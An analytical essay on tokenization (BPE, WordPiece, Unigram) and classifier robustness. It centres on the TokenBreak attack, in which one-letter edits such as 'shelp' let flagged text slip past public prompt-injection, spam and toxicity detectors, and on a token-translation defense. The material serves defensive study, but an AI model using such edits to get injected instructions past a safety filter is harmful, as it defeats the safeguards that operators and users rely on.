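A small difference in the training text can change the merge order. In a corpus where "she" occurs 30 times, "help" 20 times and "gulp" 5 times, the pair "h" and "e" occurs 50 times and merges first. After that, "s" and "he" occur together 30 times, "l" and "p" 25 times, and "he" and "l" 20 times, so training produces merge order A. If "she" occurs only 15 times and everything else stays the same, training produces merge order B.

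Whether a BPE tokenizer keeps the "help" in "shelp" depends on how the counts of "she" and "help" compare in its training text. A tokenizer trained on novels might therefore lose "help", while one trained on customer mail might keep it. Both would return "help" as a single token when someone spells it correctly.

Berglund and van der Merwe show that swapping two neighboring merges does not change how any text is tokenized if the strings they build cannot overlap, meaning that neither contains the other and no ending of one is a beginning of the other. Merge order A turns into merge order B in two swaps. The first moves s + he below l + p, which is harmless because "she" and "lp" have no letters in common. The second moves s + he below he + lp, which the condition does not cover because "she" ends in "he" and "help" begins with it. The two words share those letters in the string "shelp".

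Berglund and van der Merwe prove that two BPE segmentations can be joined at any token they have in common. After an edit, a tokenizer can therefore work outwards from the changed letter and reuse the old tokens once the new segmentation matches them. They also show that an edit can affect the rest of a text, by constructing a merge list for which a letter added to the front of a repeating string changes every later token. BPE training would never produce that particular list, and in their random tests the changes often stopped spreading.

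Merge order matters for longer words too. *Train It and Forget It* (Sawada and Goyal, 2025) uses "quantize" as an example. A tokenizer that applies its merges in the learned order might produce qu/an/tize, while the same tokenizer with its merges shuffled might produce qua/nti/ze. The two segmentations have no token in common, although the spelling is the same. A rule that minimizes the number of tokens would give quant/ize.

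### When Unigram breaks the word too

Unigram found "help" in "shelp" because the numbers favored it. In general, it keeps a key word after a stray letter only if the probability of the letter times the probability of the word exceeds the product for every other segmentation. For "shelp", the best rival is she/lp, so the condition is

p(s) × p(help) > p(she) × p(lp)

0.05 × p(help) > 0.00004

p(help) > 0.0008.

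In the toy vocabulary "help" has a probability of 0.01 and passes easily. The correctly spelled word has a much lower bar to clear. Its best rival is he/lp, with a product of 0.00006, so Unigram keeps "help" whole as long as its probability is above 0.00006. That leaves a wide gap between the two thresholds:

| p(help) | "help" | "shelp" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | help | s / help |
| 0.0005 | help | she / lp |
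| 0.00005 | he / lp | she / lp |

The correctly spelled word in the middle row is a single token, so a developer who checks the tokenizer only on correctly spelled text won't notice that one stray letter breaks the word.

The threshold also depends on how common the competing pieces are. If "lp" had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.002, "help" would need a probability above 0.008 to stay whole in "shelp". Unigram is therefore most likely to break a key word when that word is rare, it overlaps with a frequent word, and the leftover letters are also a frequent piece. A word that is vital to the support desk may have been rare in the tokenizer's training text.

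The tokenizer in *MinGram* picks the split with the fewest tokens and uses the probabilities only to break ties. Since s/help and she/lp both have two tokens, the choice between them still depends on the probabilities, with the same threshold of 0.0008.

### From new tokens to a new label

A very simple classifier shows how a different segmentation becomes an error. It gives each token a weight, adds up the weights, and flags a message as a request for help if the total is above 1. "Help" has a weight of 2.0, "she" has 0.1 and every other token has 0. For a message that consists of one mistyped word, the totals are:

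| Typed | WordPiece | BPE, order A | BPE, order B | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shelp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| helps | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| heelp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier misses "shelp" with WordPiece or merge order A but flags it with merge order B or Unigram. The weights are the same in every column, so in this example the segmentation causes the error. The classifier misses "heelp" in all four columns.

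Whether the label changes also depends on the rest of the message. Suppose the classifier had learned a weight of 1.2 for "stuck". "Help, I'm stuck" would then score 3.2. If the customer wrote "shelp" instead of "help" and WordPiece cut it into she/lp, the score would fall by 1.9 to 1.3, still above the threshold. An edit changes the label only if it removes more weight than the margin by which the message exceeded the threshold. Short messages that depend on a single key word have the smallest margins.

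BERT behaves in a broadly similar way, though its computation is far more complicated. *Adv-BERT* ranked words by how sensitive the model's output was to them. One typo in the most influential words cut accuracy on movie-review sentiment from 92.9% to 69.0%, while one in the least influential words cut it only to 91.7%.

The toy classifier exaggerates the effect of a new segmentation because it can't infer what "she" and "lp" might mean together. An encoder or a large language model can use the neighboring tokens. When Sawada and Goyal shuffled the merges of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model, its accuracy fell only from 65.6% to 61.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 86.9% to 85.3% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

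The model was trained on one set of segmentations and handled another fairly well. But the questions were correctly spelled and contained plenty of context. A small classifier would probably do worse on a short, misspelled message like "shelp pls".

### A recovered word may be a different token

The toy vocabulary left out word-boundary markers, which weaken Unigram's advantage. In a tokenizer that uses ▁, the correctly spelled word is the token "▁help". In "shelp" the marker moves to the stray letter, so the best segmentation available to Unigram is ▁s/help. Its "help" has no marker, so it is a different token from "▁help".

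*Improving Tokenisation by Alternative Treatment of Spaces* (Gow-Smith, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from BERT, whose ## convention has the same effect. The tokenizer splits "beatable" into "beat" and "able", and "unbeatable" into "un", "beat" and "able". Both splits are sensible, but "beat" has ID 3786 in the first word and 19442 in the second.

In the toy classifier, the weight of 2.0 therefore belongs to "▁help". The classifier learns a separate weight for unmarked "help" from words that contain it, perhaps "unhelpful", which doesn't signal a request. If that weight is 0, "shelp" scores 0 under Unigram and the classifier misses it, even though the tokenizer produced "help" as a token. If the weight is 1.5, the classifier flags the message.

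A stray letter at the end causes no such trouble. "Helps" becomes ▁help/s, and the classifier gets the ID it knows.

The Unigram condition also becomes stricter, because it now depends on the probability of unmarked "help". That is usually much lower than the probability of "▁help", since the unmarked form occurs only where no space comes before it. The vocabulary may not even contain the unmarked form. Gow-Smith and colleagues trained BPE and Unigram tokenizers with 16,000 entries each on a million sentences from Wikipedia. About 9% of the entries duplicated another entry except for the marker, so only about 1,400 strings in each vocabulary appeared both with and without it.

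Some of their examples show the vocabulary and the rule at work separately. They also trained versions that make each space a token of its own, so that a word has the same token wherever it stands. This table leaves out the markers:

| Word | Version | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unequal | usual markers | un / equ / al | un / equ / al | un / e / qual |
| unequal | separate spaces | une / qual | une / qual | un / equal |
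| unaccessible | usual markers | un / ac / cess / ible | un / acc / ess / ible | un / ac / ces / s / ible |
| unaccessible | separate spaces | un / accessible | una / c / cess / ible | un / accessible |

With the usual markers, BPE, WordPiece and Unigram all split "equal" and "accessible", and Unigram splits "accessible" into the most pieces. Unigram's rule doesn't help here, most likely because the unmarked words are missing from the vocabulary or have too low a probability.

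When spaces are separate tokens, each tokenizer has "equal" and "accessible" as tokens it can use anywhere, and the outcome resembles the toy example. Unigram recovers both words, while WordPiece recovers neither because "une" and "una" are longer matches than "un". BPE recovers "accessible" but not "equal", which fits a rule that depends on merge order. These are only two words, though, and Gow-Smith and colleagues took them from earlier papers that criticized existing tokenizers.

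Pre-tokenization can even reverse the ranking of the algorithms. If someone types "(help", BERT's tokenizer splits at the bracket and WordPiece processes "help" separately, so the word keeps its usual ID. A Unigram tokenizer that splits only at spaces would have to use the form of "help" without the leading-space marker, which has a different ID.

### A prediction for real classifiers

If the segmentation rule matters in the way these examples suggest, Unigram should make a classifier more robust only against edits that leave the key word intact inside a longer string. Its advantage should be largest when the extra letters come before the word, because WordPiece and BPE can both keep a word intact when the extra letters come after it. An edit can also damage a long key word but leave a shorter word inside it intact, as in "helpdeks", which still contains "help".

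Some indirect evidence supports the difference between front and back. Gow-Smith and colleagues tested how well tokenizers with the usual markers split English words between their meaningful parts. They scored each tokenizer by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with every boundary the tokenizer misses and every cut it makes in the wrong place.

| Algorithm | Words with a prefix | Words with a suffix |
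|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 32.2 | 53.4 |
| BPE | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| Unigram | 63.6 | 60.5 |

Unigram leads WordPiece by 31 points on words with a prefix but by only 7 on words with a suffix. Its lead over BPE is 23 points for prefixes and 11 for suffixes. Gow-Smith and colleagues suggest that the algorithm itself plays an important role, because the three vocabularies contained similar numbers of prefixes, between 107 and 123. A random letter typed in front of a word may behave differently from a prefix such as "un", which is a frequent string that all three tokenizers saw in training.

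Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026), in *SuTRA*, tested actual edits, in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati. They applied small changes, including typos and replaced suffixes, to 10,000 words in each language and measured how often the change altered the tokens covering the word's root. Lower scores are better:

| Algorithm | Hindi | Marathi | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.228 | 0.324 | 0.296 |
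| Unigram | 0.232 | 0.340 | 0.308 |
| WordPiece | 0.249 | 0.355 | 0.316 |

The differences are small, and Unigram comes second to BPE in all three languages. This rules out a large general advantage for Unigram, at least in these languages and for this mixture of edits. It doesn't test the prediction directly, because the scores average over all the edits, which could hide a gain on one kind. The scores also measure tokenization rather than the labels a classifier assigns.

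A proper test would count label changes separately for edits around the key word and edits inside it. If classifiers with Unigram tokenizers had the same advantage on both, the tokenizer's ability to find the intact word could not explain it, and the cause would more likely be some other difference between the models.

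## Do public classifiers fail at different rates according to their tokenizer?

In June 2025, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, reported results that seem to show clearly that failure rates differ by tokenizer. Its researchers attacked nine public classifiers, and the attacks caused no missed detections in the three with Unigram tokenizers. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) identifies the tokenizer as the root cause of the failures and advises companies to choose classifiers that use Unigram.

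The nine classifiers covered three tasks: detecting spam, toxic language and prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model follow an outsider's instructions. For each task the team took one classifier per algorithm and gave it 1,000 samples. They made small character edits that left the text readable and counted how many of the flagged texts lost their flag. These are the attack success rates:

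| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.09% | 11.90% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.28% | 78.93% | 0% |
| Toxicity | 25.26% | 76.05% | 0% |

WordPiece classifiers had the highest failure rate in every task, and BPE classifiers had the second highest. Evans and colleagues attribute this to both algorithms splitting text from left to right. But BPE applies its merges by rank, and with a favorable merge order it can keep a key word that WordPiece loses, so one would roughly expect BPE to fail less often than WordPiece.

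The WordPiece spam classifier lost almost four fifths of its detections, while the Unigram one lost none. That gap is too large to come from an unlucky draw of 1,000 texts, but the table alone is not enough to attribute it to the tokenizers.

### What a zero allows

A rate of zero in a finite test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each edited text had a probability p of losing its flag, the chance of seeing no losses in n texts would be (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives this outcome a 5% chance is

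p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Here n is the number of texts the classifier had flagged before the edits. For the three Unigram classifiers, the bounds are:

| Task | Flagged before editing, of 1,000 | Upper 95% bound on the attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | about 356 | 0.8% |
| Spam | about 877 | 0.3% |
| Toxicity | about 998 | 0.3% |

The bounds are tight, and even the loosest is below the best BPE result. But they assume the texts are independent, and collections of spam or injection attempts often contain many near-copies. They also apply only to these three classifiers under this one attack.

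For a buyer who wants to know about Unigram classifiers in general, the sample size is the number of classifiers, which is only three, rather than the number of texts. With n = 3, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63%. Even if the three were a random sample of all Unigram classifiers, more than half of the others could still lose detections to the same edits.

### The injection detector that missed most injections

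A more practical problem is that the Unigram injection classifier flagged only 35.6% of the 1,000 unedited samples, as the first row of that table shows. Its perfect score excludes the roughly 644 it missed.

The WordPiece injection classifier lost 11.90% of its detections. If it had flagged more than 40.4% of the original injections, it would still catch more of the edited ones than the Unigram classifier, which caught 35.6% (40.4% × 0.881 ≈ 35.6%). If it had flagged 90% of the originals, for example, it would still catch about 79% after the edits. Anyone choosing an injection filter by attack success rate alone could therefore pick the one that catches fewer edited injections.

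The low detection rate may even have contributed to the Unigram model's zero. The model flagged only a third of the injections, probably the most blatant ones, and their scores may have been far above its threshold. The other injection classifiers may have flagged more borderline texts, whose scores could more easily fall below the threshold. This can't explain the zeros for spam and toxicity, where the Unigram classifiers flagged most of the samples.

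Attack success rate also doesn't measure false alarms. A program that labels every message as toxic would detect 100% of toxic messages, and its attack success rate would be zero because no edit could change the label. The toxicity classifier's 99.8% detection rate may well reflect good training, but neither that nor a low attack success rate rules out frequent false alarms, which can only be measured on harmless messages.

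### Everything else that changes with the tokenizer

Each cell of HiddenLayer's comparison contains one model, so the tokenization algorithm varies along with the architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning data, handling of capitals and vocabulary size. This is why Altıntaş and colleagues trained their own models instead of comparing published ones such as Qwen 3 and Llama 3.

The problem is most serious for Unigram. DeBERTa-v2 and DeBERTa-v3 are the only model families with Unigram that Evans and colleagues list. DeBERTa models use a different attention mechanism from BERT and RoBERTa, and these two versions have a vocabulary about four times the size of BERT's. If the three Unigram classifiers came from these families, as the list suggests, the results can't separate the effect of Unigram from the effects of DeBERTa's other features.

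The results also vary widely within each algorithm. The BPE toxicity classifier lost flags at 12 times the rate of the BPE injection classifier, and the WordPiece rates differ by a factor of almost seven. BPE did better than WordPiece within each task, but the BPE toxicity classifier (25.26%) lost flags at more than twice the rate of the WordPiece injection classifier (11.90%). Something besides the segmentation rule has a large effect, perhaps the task, the training data or how heavily each classifier relies on single words.

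With so few models, the consistent ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. If the tokenizer made no difference and each of the three classifiers in a task was equally likely to come out best, Unigram would win all three tasks with probability (1/3)³, or about 4%. If a sweep by BPE or WordPiece would have seemed just as striking, the relevant probability is that of any one tokenizer winning all three, which is about 11%. This calculation ignores the size of the gaps, which does count in favor of a real difference between the Unigram classifiers and the rest, but doesn't show whether the difference comes from Unigram or from other features of DeBERTa.

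The attack is another limitation. The team used the same search on all nine classifiers, based on a technique they had discovered by getting past a classifier that turned out to be vulnerable. A fairer test would give someone the same time to develop an attack specifically against the Unigram models. As the "heelp" example showed, Unigram has no special protection when an edit damages the inside of a key word, so a zero under one kind of edit is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds.

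HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the result. Its post recommends one of its products, ShadowGenes, which identifies a model's family, and that information is worth more if the family determines the vulnerability. This is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though not a reason to think the numbers are wrong. No independent team appears to have repeated it by October 2026.

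### Can the model family predict the weakness?

Evans and colleagues recommend Unigram, and also argue that a classifier's model family predicts whether it is vulnerable, because each family normally comes with one tokenizer. They report that their predictions were right for every DeBERTa-v2 or v3 model they encountered and that DistilBERT models were always susceptible. They describe a classifier with DistilBERT and WordPiece as "almost certainly susceptible".

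The evidence for this claim goes beyond the nine classifiers. The team first ran automated tests on many public Hugging Face models, then looked for what the resistant ones had in common and found that they used Unigram. That is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, and correct predictions on new models would be good evidence for it. But the post doesn't give the number of predictions or how many were for models the team hadn't already examined, so it is hard to judge how much they support the claim.

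"Susceptible" is also a coarse category, because it groups the BPE injection classifier, which kept about 98% of its detections, with the WordPiece spam classifier, which kept 21%. In a separate demonstration, three altered prompts all got past a protection model that used BPE. This shows that the attack can work against such a model, but not how often. The 2.09% success rate in the main comparison suggests that it rarely works against some BPE classifiers.

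The claim about families and the claim about algorithms are hard to tell apart because they usually predict the same thing. Their predictions differ for two families missing from the HiddenLayer list. The first version of DeBERTa uses BPE, so it should be vulnerable if the algorithm is responsible and resistant if DeBERTa's design is. XLM-RoBERTa is designed like RoBERTa but uses Unigram, so it should be resistant if the algorithm is responsible and vulnerable if the design is. Testing several fine-tuned classifiers from each family would be easy. It wouldn't settle the matter, since the training data and vocabularies would still differ, but finding XLM-RoBERTa vulnerable would weaken the case for choosing Unigram models.

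### Same tokenizer, different damage

Other researchers have measured how related models perform on text with random typing errors. This test differs from an attacker's search, but it can show whether models with the same tokenizer fail at similar rates.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, replaced random characters in English sentences and measured the effect on embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector. The score was how well the similarity of two vectors matched human ratings of how similar the sentences were. For each model they fitted the curve

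score(ε) / score(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

where ε is the share of characters replaced, A is the part of the score that noise can destroy, and k is the decay rate. A higher k means that the model loses quality faster. Nine of their models had been trained specifically to compare sentences. With 10% of characters replaced, those nine kept between 51% and 63% of their original score.

Models with the same tokenizer behaved more alike. Tao and colleagues measured the spread between the nine curves as the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 14.2% across all nine, 5.6% among the models they grouped under the MiniLM tokenizer, and 8.6% among those grouped under BERT's WordPiece. When they removed whole words instead of changing characters, the spread across all nine was only 2.2%, which fits the idea that the differences between models come from how damaged words are split.

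The tokenizer may not fully explain the smaller spreads. When counting changed tokens, the paper lists MiniLM and a BERT-based model under a single WordPiece tokenizer. The two groups therefore seem to differ more by model family than by tokenizer, and related models might behave alike for other reasons.

The decay rates of individual models make the family claim look doubtful:

| Model | Algorithm | Trained to compare sentences | Decay rate k |
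|---|---|---|---|
| gtr-t5-base | Unigram | yes | 5.68 |
| e5-large-v2 | WordPiece | yes | 7.21 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | WordPiece | yes | 8.70 |
| bert-base-uncased | WordPiece | no | 12.91 |
| bert-large-uncased | WordPiece | no | 24.21 |
| roberta-base | BPE | no | 28.82 |

The Unigram model has the lowest rate, as HiddenLayer's advice would suggest. But the large plain BERT model decays almost twice as fast as the base one, even though both use the same tokenizer. The BERT-based models trained to compare sentences decay more slowly than either. RoBERTa, which uses BPE, does worse than both plain BERT models, whereas BPE beat WordPiece in all three HiddenLayer tasks. The rates for the last three models need some caution because those models were not trained to produce useful sentence vectors.

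Training can also bring different models closer together. Tao and colleagues used the same recipe to train eight encoders, with different designs and several tokenizers, to compare sentences. The spread between the encoders under character noise fell from 29.7% to 13.0%, although each kept its own tokenizer. Comparing public classifiers that were fine-tuned in different ways would therefore mix the effect of fine-tuning with that of the tokenizer.

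The Unigram model lost quality most slowly, even though its segmentations changed more than those of any other tokenizer in the study. With 10% of characters replaced, they changed by 0.86 token edits per original token, compared with 0.72 for WordPiece and 0.66 to 0.71 for three BPE tokenizers. Stable segmentation therefore doesn't explain the model's robustness to random errors.

In the Indian languages that Rathore and colleagues studied, Unigram has no clear lead on a second measure of stability, the overlap between a word's tokens before and after a small edit. A score of 1 means the two sets of tokens are identical, and 0 means they share none. In Hindi, Unigram scored 0.363, BPE 0.386 and WordPiece 0.413. In Gujarati, all three scored between 0.314 and 0.320.

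Large language models used as classifiers can also differ in robustness to typos within a family. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by what the user wanted, without giving the models any training examples. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many percentage points as they did for its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test used 500 messages and one random set of typos, and a ratio can become very large when the smaller loss is close to zero. Both models use BPE, so a rule based on family and tokenizer would not have predicted the difference between them.

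A multilingual model that uses Unigram can be more robust than one that uses BPE for reasons other than the tokenizer. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025), typos lowered the performance of Google's mT5 models, which use Unigram, by an average of 2.27%, compared with 3.67% for Falcon and 4.27% for BLOOM, which both use BPE. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to mT5's much larger amount of training data, and partly to the way the models learned to predict text. The mT5 models have the same components and differ only in size, yet the largest was the most robust of all the models tested and the smallest was the most vulnerable in the series.

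## What happens when the segmentation changes but the trained classifier does not?

HiddenLayer's full paper, *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025), identifies the Unigram spam classifier as an XLM-RoBERTa model, so DeBERTa's design can't explain all three of the Unigram zeros. But the nine classifiers also differ in training data, vocabulary and much else, and these differences could still affect the results.

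A cleaner test fixes a trained classifier's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and changes only how the text is split into tokens. If the same text then gets a different label, the architecture and training data can't be the reason, because both are the same in each run. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out that splitting the text differently is also cleaner than adding typos or paraphrasing, because those change the text itself.

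Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, define the ideal outcome formally. T(x) is the set of all token sequences that spell the string x when joined. A model f is invariant to tokenization if

f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any t₁ and t₂ in T(x).

With the toy vocabulary, T("help") has five members: help, he/lp, he/l/p, h/e/lp and h/e/l/p. The tokenizer produces only one of them, so the classifier never learns that the other four spell the same word.

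Changing the segmentation puts the trained classifier at a disadvantage, even if the new segmentation is better. A fall in errors is therefore more informative than a rise. A rise may be due to the unfamiliar tokens, but if errors fall despite them, the new segmentation has probably restored information that the old one had destroyed.

### Translating Unigram's pieces

A trained classifier works only with the token IDs it was trained on, so Schulz and colleagues built a defense that converts another tokenizer's output into those IDs. A Unigram tokenizer first splits the text. The defense then looks up each piece in the classifier's WordPiece vocabulary and passes the matching ID to the classifier. If a piece isn't in the vocabulary, the classifier's own tokenizer splits it further.

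With word-boundary markers, "shelp" goes through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| WordPiece alone, for comparison | she / ##lp |
| Unigram | ▁s / help |
| Marker removed | s / help |
| Lookup in the WordPiece vocabulary | ID of the word "s", ID of the word "help" |

In WordPiece's vocabulary, the unmarked "help" is the standalone word, so the translation restores the ID of the correctly spelled word. A classifier with its own Unigram tokenizer would get only "help" without the ▁. In the toy classifier, the score rises from 0.1 to 2.0, and the classifier flags the message again.

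The published pseudocode doesn't remove the ▁, but a working version must, because almost every ordinary word would otherwise fail the lookup.

The translation also adds a word boundary. It produces the two IDs for "s help", as if the customer had typed a space. Changing only the segmentation would give s/##help, and "##help" has a separate embedding from "help". Some of the benefit may therefore come from the added boundary.

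That boundary could also cause false alarms. If Unigram splits "unhelpful" into ▁un/help/ful, the toy classifier receives the word "help" after translation and flags a complaint about unhelpful staff as a request for help.

Schulz and colleagues also tested BPE classifiers but give no pseudocode for them. The lookup is harder for BPE because a byte-level vocabulary can contain both "Ġhelp" and "help". Looking up Unigram's "help" directly would find the token without the space marker, but the classifier learned its key word mostly from "Ġhelp". The program would have to put a space in front of the piece to restore "Ġhelp".

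### How many lost flags came back

The team tested the defense on the six WordPiece and BPE classifiers from its main comparison, giving each 1,000 samples. It reports percentages, which are converted to counts below.

| Classifier | Flagged before editing | Lost without translation | Lost with translation | Share of losses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece, injection | 588 | 70 (11.90%) | 1 (0.17%) | 99% |
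| WordPiece, spam | 992 | 783 (78.93%) | 295 (29.74%) | 62% |
| WordPiece, toxicity | 785 | 597 (76.05%) | 180 (22.93%) | 70% |
| BPE, injection | 622 | 13 (2.09%) | 0 (0%) | 100% |
| BPE, spam | 981 | 42 (4.28%) | 40 (4.08%) | 5% |
| BPE, toxicity | 784 | 198 (25.26%) | 148 (18.88%) | 25% |

The mean attack success rate fell from 33.09% to 12.63%, but the WordPiece spam and toxicity classifiers account for more than 80% of that drop.

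For WordPiece, this is good evidence that the segmentation caused most of the errors. The classifiers lost far fewer flags even though the weights were the same and the tokens were unfamiliar. With translation, the WordPiece injection classifier still flagged 587 edited samples, more than the 356 unedited samples that the Unigram classifier had flagged.

Several things could explain the remaining 295 spam messages and 180 toxic ones. Unigram may have broken the key word too, or the WordPiece vocabulary may have had no entry for it. The stray letter, now a separate token, may have lowered the score, and so may new splits elsewhere in the message. Schulz and colleagues don't say how often each happened.

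One comparison suggests that good segmentation alone does not fully protect a classifier. On the toxicity task, the Unigram classifier lost no flags. The WordPiece classifier lost 180, even though the translation segmented its input with the Unigram classifier's tokenizer. A classifier may benefit fully from Unigram's segmentation only if it was trained on it. However, the two classifiers faced different edits, because the search tailored them to each classifier.

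The evidence for BPE is much weaker. The spam result is based on only two messages, and the injection result on 13. Only the toxicity classifier had many losses to recover, and it recovered a quarter of them. Either the segmentation had little to do with most of the BPE errors, or the translation found the right words and returned the wrong IDs. Running the test once with "help" and once with "Ġhelp" would help distinguish these explanations.

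Schulz and colleagues don't report accuracy on unedited text after translation or any test of the defense on harmless text, so its rate of false alarms is unknown.

They also don't state whether they repeated the search for edits against the defended classifiers. They apparently didn't, because every percentage with translation matches a whole number of texts out of those that the undefended classifier had flagged. A new search would have started from the texts that the defended classifier flagged, and that number is unlikely to have stayed the same each time. If they reused the old edits, 12.63% is probably too low for an attacker who knows about the defense.

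### What unfamiliar cuts do to clean text

An older experiment gives some idea of the missing accuracy figure. Hiraoka and Iwakura (2023), in *Downstream Task-Oriented Neural Tokenizer Optimization with Vocabulary Restriction as Post Processing*, trained small text classifiers with WordPiece, BPE and Unigram tokenizers and then froze the weights. One of their tests replaced each tokenizer with a new Unigram-style one that used only the tokens the classifier already knew. The table shows F1 scores for the labels on two of the six datasets:

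| Dataset | Trained with | Own tokenizer | New Unigram tokenizer | Best of 100 segmentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English tweets | WordPiece | 76.15 | 75.86 | 96.38 |
| | BPE | 76.21 | 76.34 | 96.10 |
| | Unigram | 77.50 | 77.39 | 90.57 |
| Product type from Chinese reviews | WordPiece | 48.16 | 47.46 | 74.51 |
| | BPE | 48.23 | 47.63 | 76.02 |
| | Unigram | 48.15 | 48.13 | 71.94 |

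The new tokenizer hardly changed the scores. The largest loss on any dataset was 0.70 points, so a classifier trained with WordPiece or BPE can handle clean text segmented by Unigram.

HiddenLayer's translation probably reduces accuracy more than Hiraoka and Iwakura's change of tokenizer did. Hiraoka and Iwakura had trained their classifiers on varied segmentations, so the new segmentations differed less from those used in training. They had also fitted the new tokenizer to segmentations that worked well for each classifier on the training data.

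The last column shows how much a label can depend on the segmentation. Hiraoka and Iwakura tried 100 segmentations of each test text and used the correct label to pick the best one. This raised the BPE classifier's score on tweets from 76 to 96. Most of the tweets it had misclassified therefore had at least one segmentation that produced the right label without any change to the spelling or the classifier's weights.

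No real system could do this, because it would need to know the correct label first. A hundred attempts also give the classifier many chances to label a borderline tweet correctly by luck. Likewise, many tweets it labeled correctly probably had a segmentation that would have led it to the wrong label.

Finding the helpful segmentation without the label is much harder. In *Joint Optimization of Tokenization and Downstream Model*, Hiraoka, Takase and colleagues (2021) froze a similar classifier and trained only its tokenizer to reduce classification errors. This raised the score on English tweets from 77.21 to 77.77.

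### A BPE model with WordPiece's rule

Sawada and Goyal's experiment with shuffled merges, described earlier, was part of a larger test of whether a BPE model still works without its merge list. They ran the test because that list can reveal what text a company trained its tokenizer on. They kept the vocabulary and weights of Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and split its prompts into tokens by other rules.

One alternative method applies WordPiece's longest-match rule to the BPE vocabulary. Another picks the segmentation with the fewest tokens. The others deliberately damage the segmentation by shuffling the merges, deleting nearly all of them, or splitting the text into single characters.

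The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions (ARC and MMLU), translating into English, and continuing scientific papers from their opening sentences. COMET measures translation quality, and MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing. "Distance" is the amount of editing needed to turn the new token sequence into the standard one.

| Segmentation | Distance | ARC | MMLU | German (COMET) | Czech (COMET) | Continuation (MAUVE) |
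|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BPE | 0 | 86.9% | 65.6% | 0.502 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| Longest match | 0.165 | 90.3% | 70.5% | 0.495 | 0.633 | 0.985 |
| Fewest tokens | 0.139 | 86.3% | 67.8% | 0.494 | 0.633 | 0.927 |
| Shuffled merges | 0.959 | 85.3% | 61.7% | 0.478 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| Single characters | 0.964 | 86.0% | 62.4% | 0.479 | 0.520 | 0.399 |
| Most merges deleted | 0.966 | 86.0% | 62.8% | 0.483 | 0.531 | 0.170 |

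The three damaging changes ruined the continuations but lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions by at most four points. Segmenting by longest match or fewest tokens did not harm the continuations and did little or no harm to the multiple-choice answers.

Longest match even raised the ARC score by 3.4 points and the MMLU score by 4.9, which is odd because the model was never trained on that segmentation. Sawada and Goyal suggest that BPE training favors compression, so rules that compress well suit the model. That could explain why the scores did not fall, but not why they rose. Sawada and Goyal tested only one model, so other models may not show the same gain.

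Translation from Czech did get worse. Sawada and Goyal call the losses in translation small, but the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell from 18.4 to 12.8 with longest match and to 3.5 with shuffled merges. The COMET scores for these two methods are the same, however.

The longest-match row is the most useful for comparing algorithms because it applies WordPiece's rule to a BPE model. On correctly spelled questions, the change in segmentation did not hurt the model's performance. The small distance shows that the two rules agree on most ordinary words, so the model had little to adapt to. The toy examples suggest that the rules differ more on strings like "phelp", but Sawada and Goyal didn't test misspelled prompts.

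They did find a clue to why some texts suffer more than others. In the German test, the translations of some sentences changed a lot even though few of their tokens had changed. These sentences tended to contain a token with an unusually small embedding, a sign that the token was rare in the model's training data. Their smallest embedding had a length of about 1,600, compared with 2,700 to 2,900 in sentences whose translations changed little despite many changed tokens. One rare token can therefore matter more than many changed tokens. If the same is true of classifiers, a piece like "lp" could do harm in itself, in addition to the harm from losing "help".

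### From language models to classifiers

Multiple-choice questions like those in ARC and MMLU resemble classification, since the model has to pick one of a few answers. But the small losses on these benchmarks are only weak evidence that classifiers handle unfamiliar segmentations fairly well, because other models did much worse.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models unchanged English text with randomly chosen, finer segmentations. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Sawada and Goyal used an earlier Qwen model, so the effect they found may be smaller than average.

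BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is the closest test to two-label classification. On it, Llama's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 67.0%, Qwen's from 84.8% to 79.8% and OLMo's from 71.0% to 67.0%.

Zheng and colleagues also asked Llama which of two words was misspelled, when one contained a spelling mistake and the other was correct but segmented in an unusual way. Llama could repeat 92.0% of the unusually segmented words, but it could barely distinguish them from misspelled ones. It chose correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

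Large language models learn some of their tolerance to changes in segmentation during training. Jain and colleagues measured how much segmenting a prompt differently shifted the vectors inside OLMo-2-7B at successive stages of its training. The shift shrank as training progressed in every layer they examined except the last, and the shift caused by typos followed the same pattern. A small encoder may never learn as much tolerance, and fine-tuning on a narrow task may not add any.

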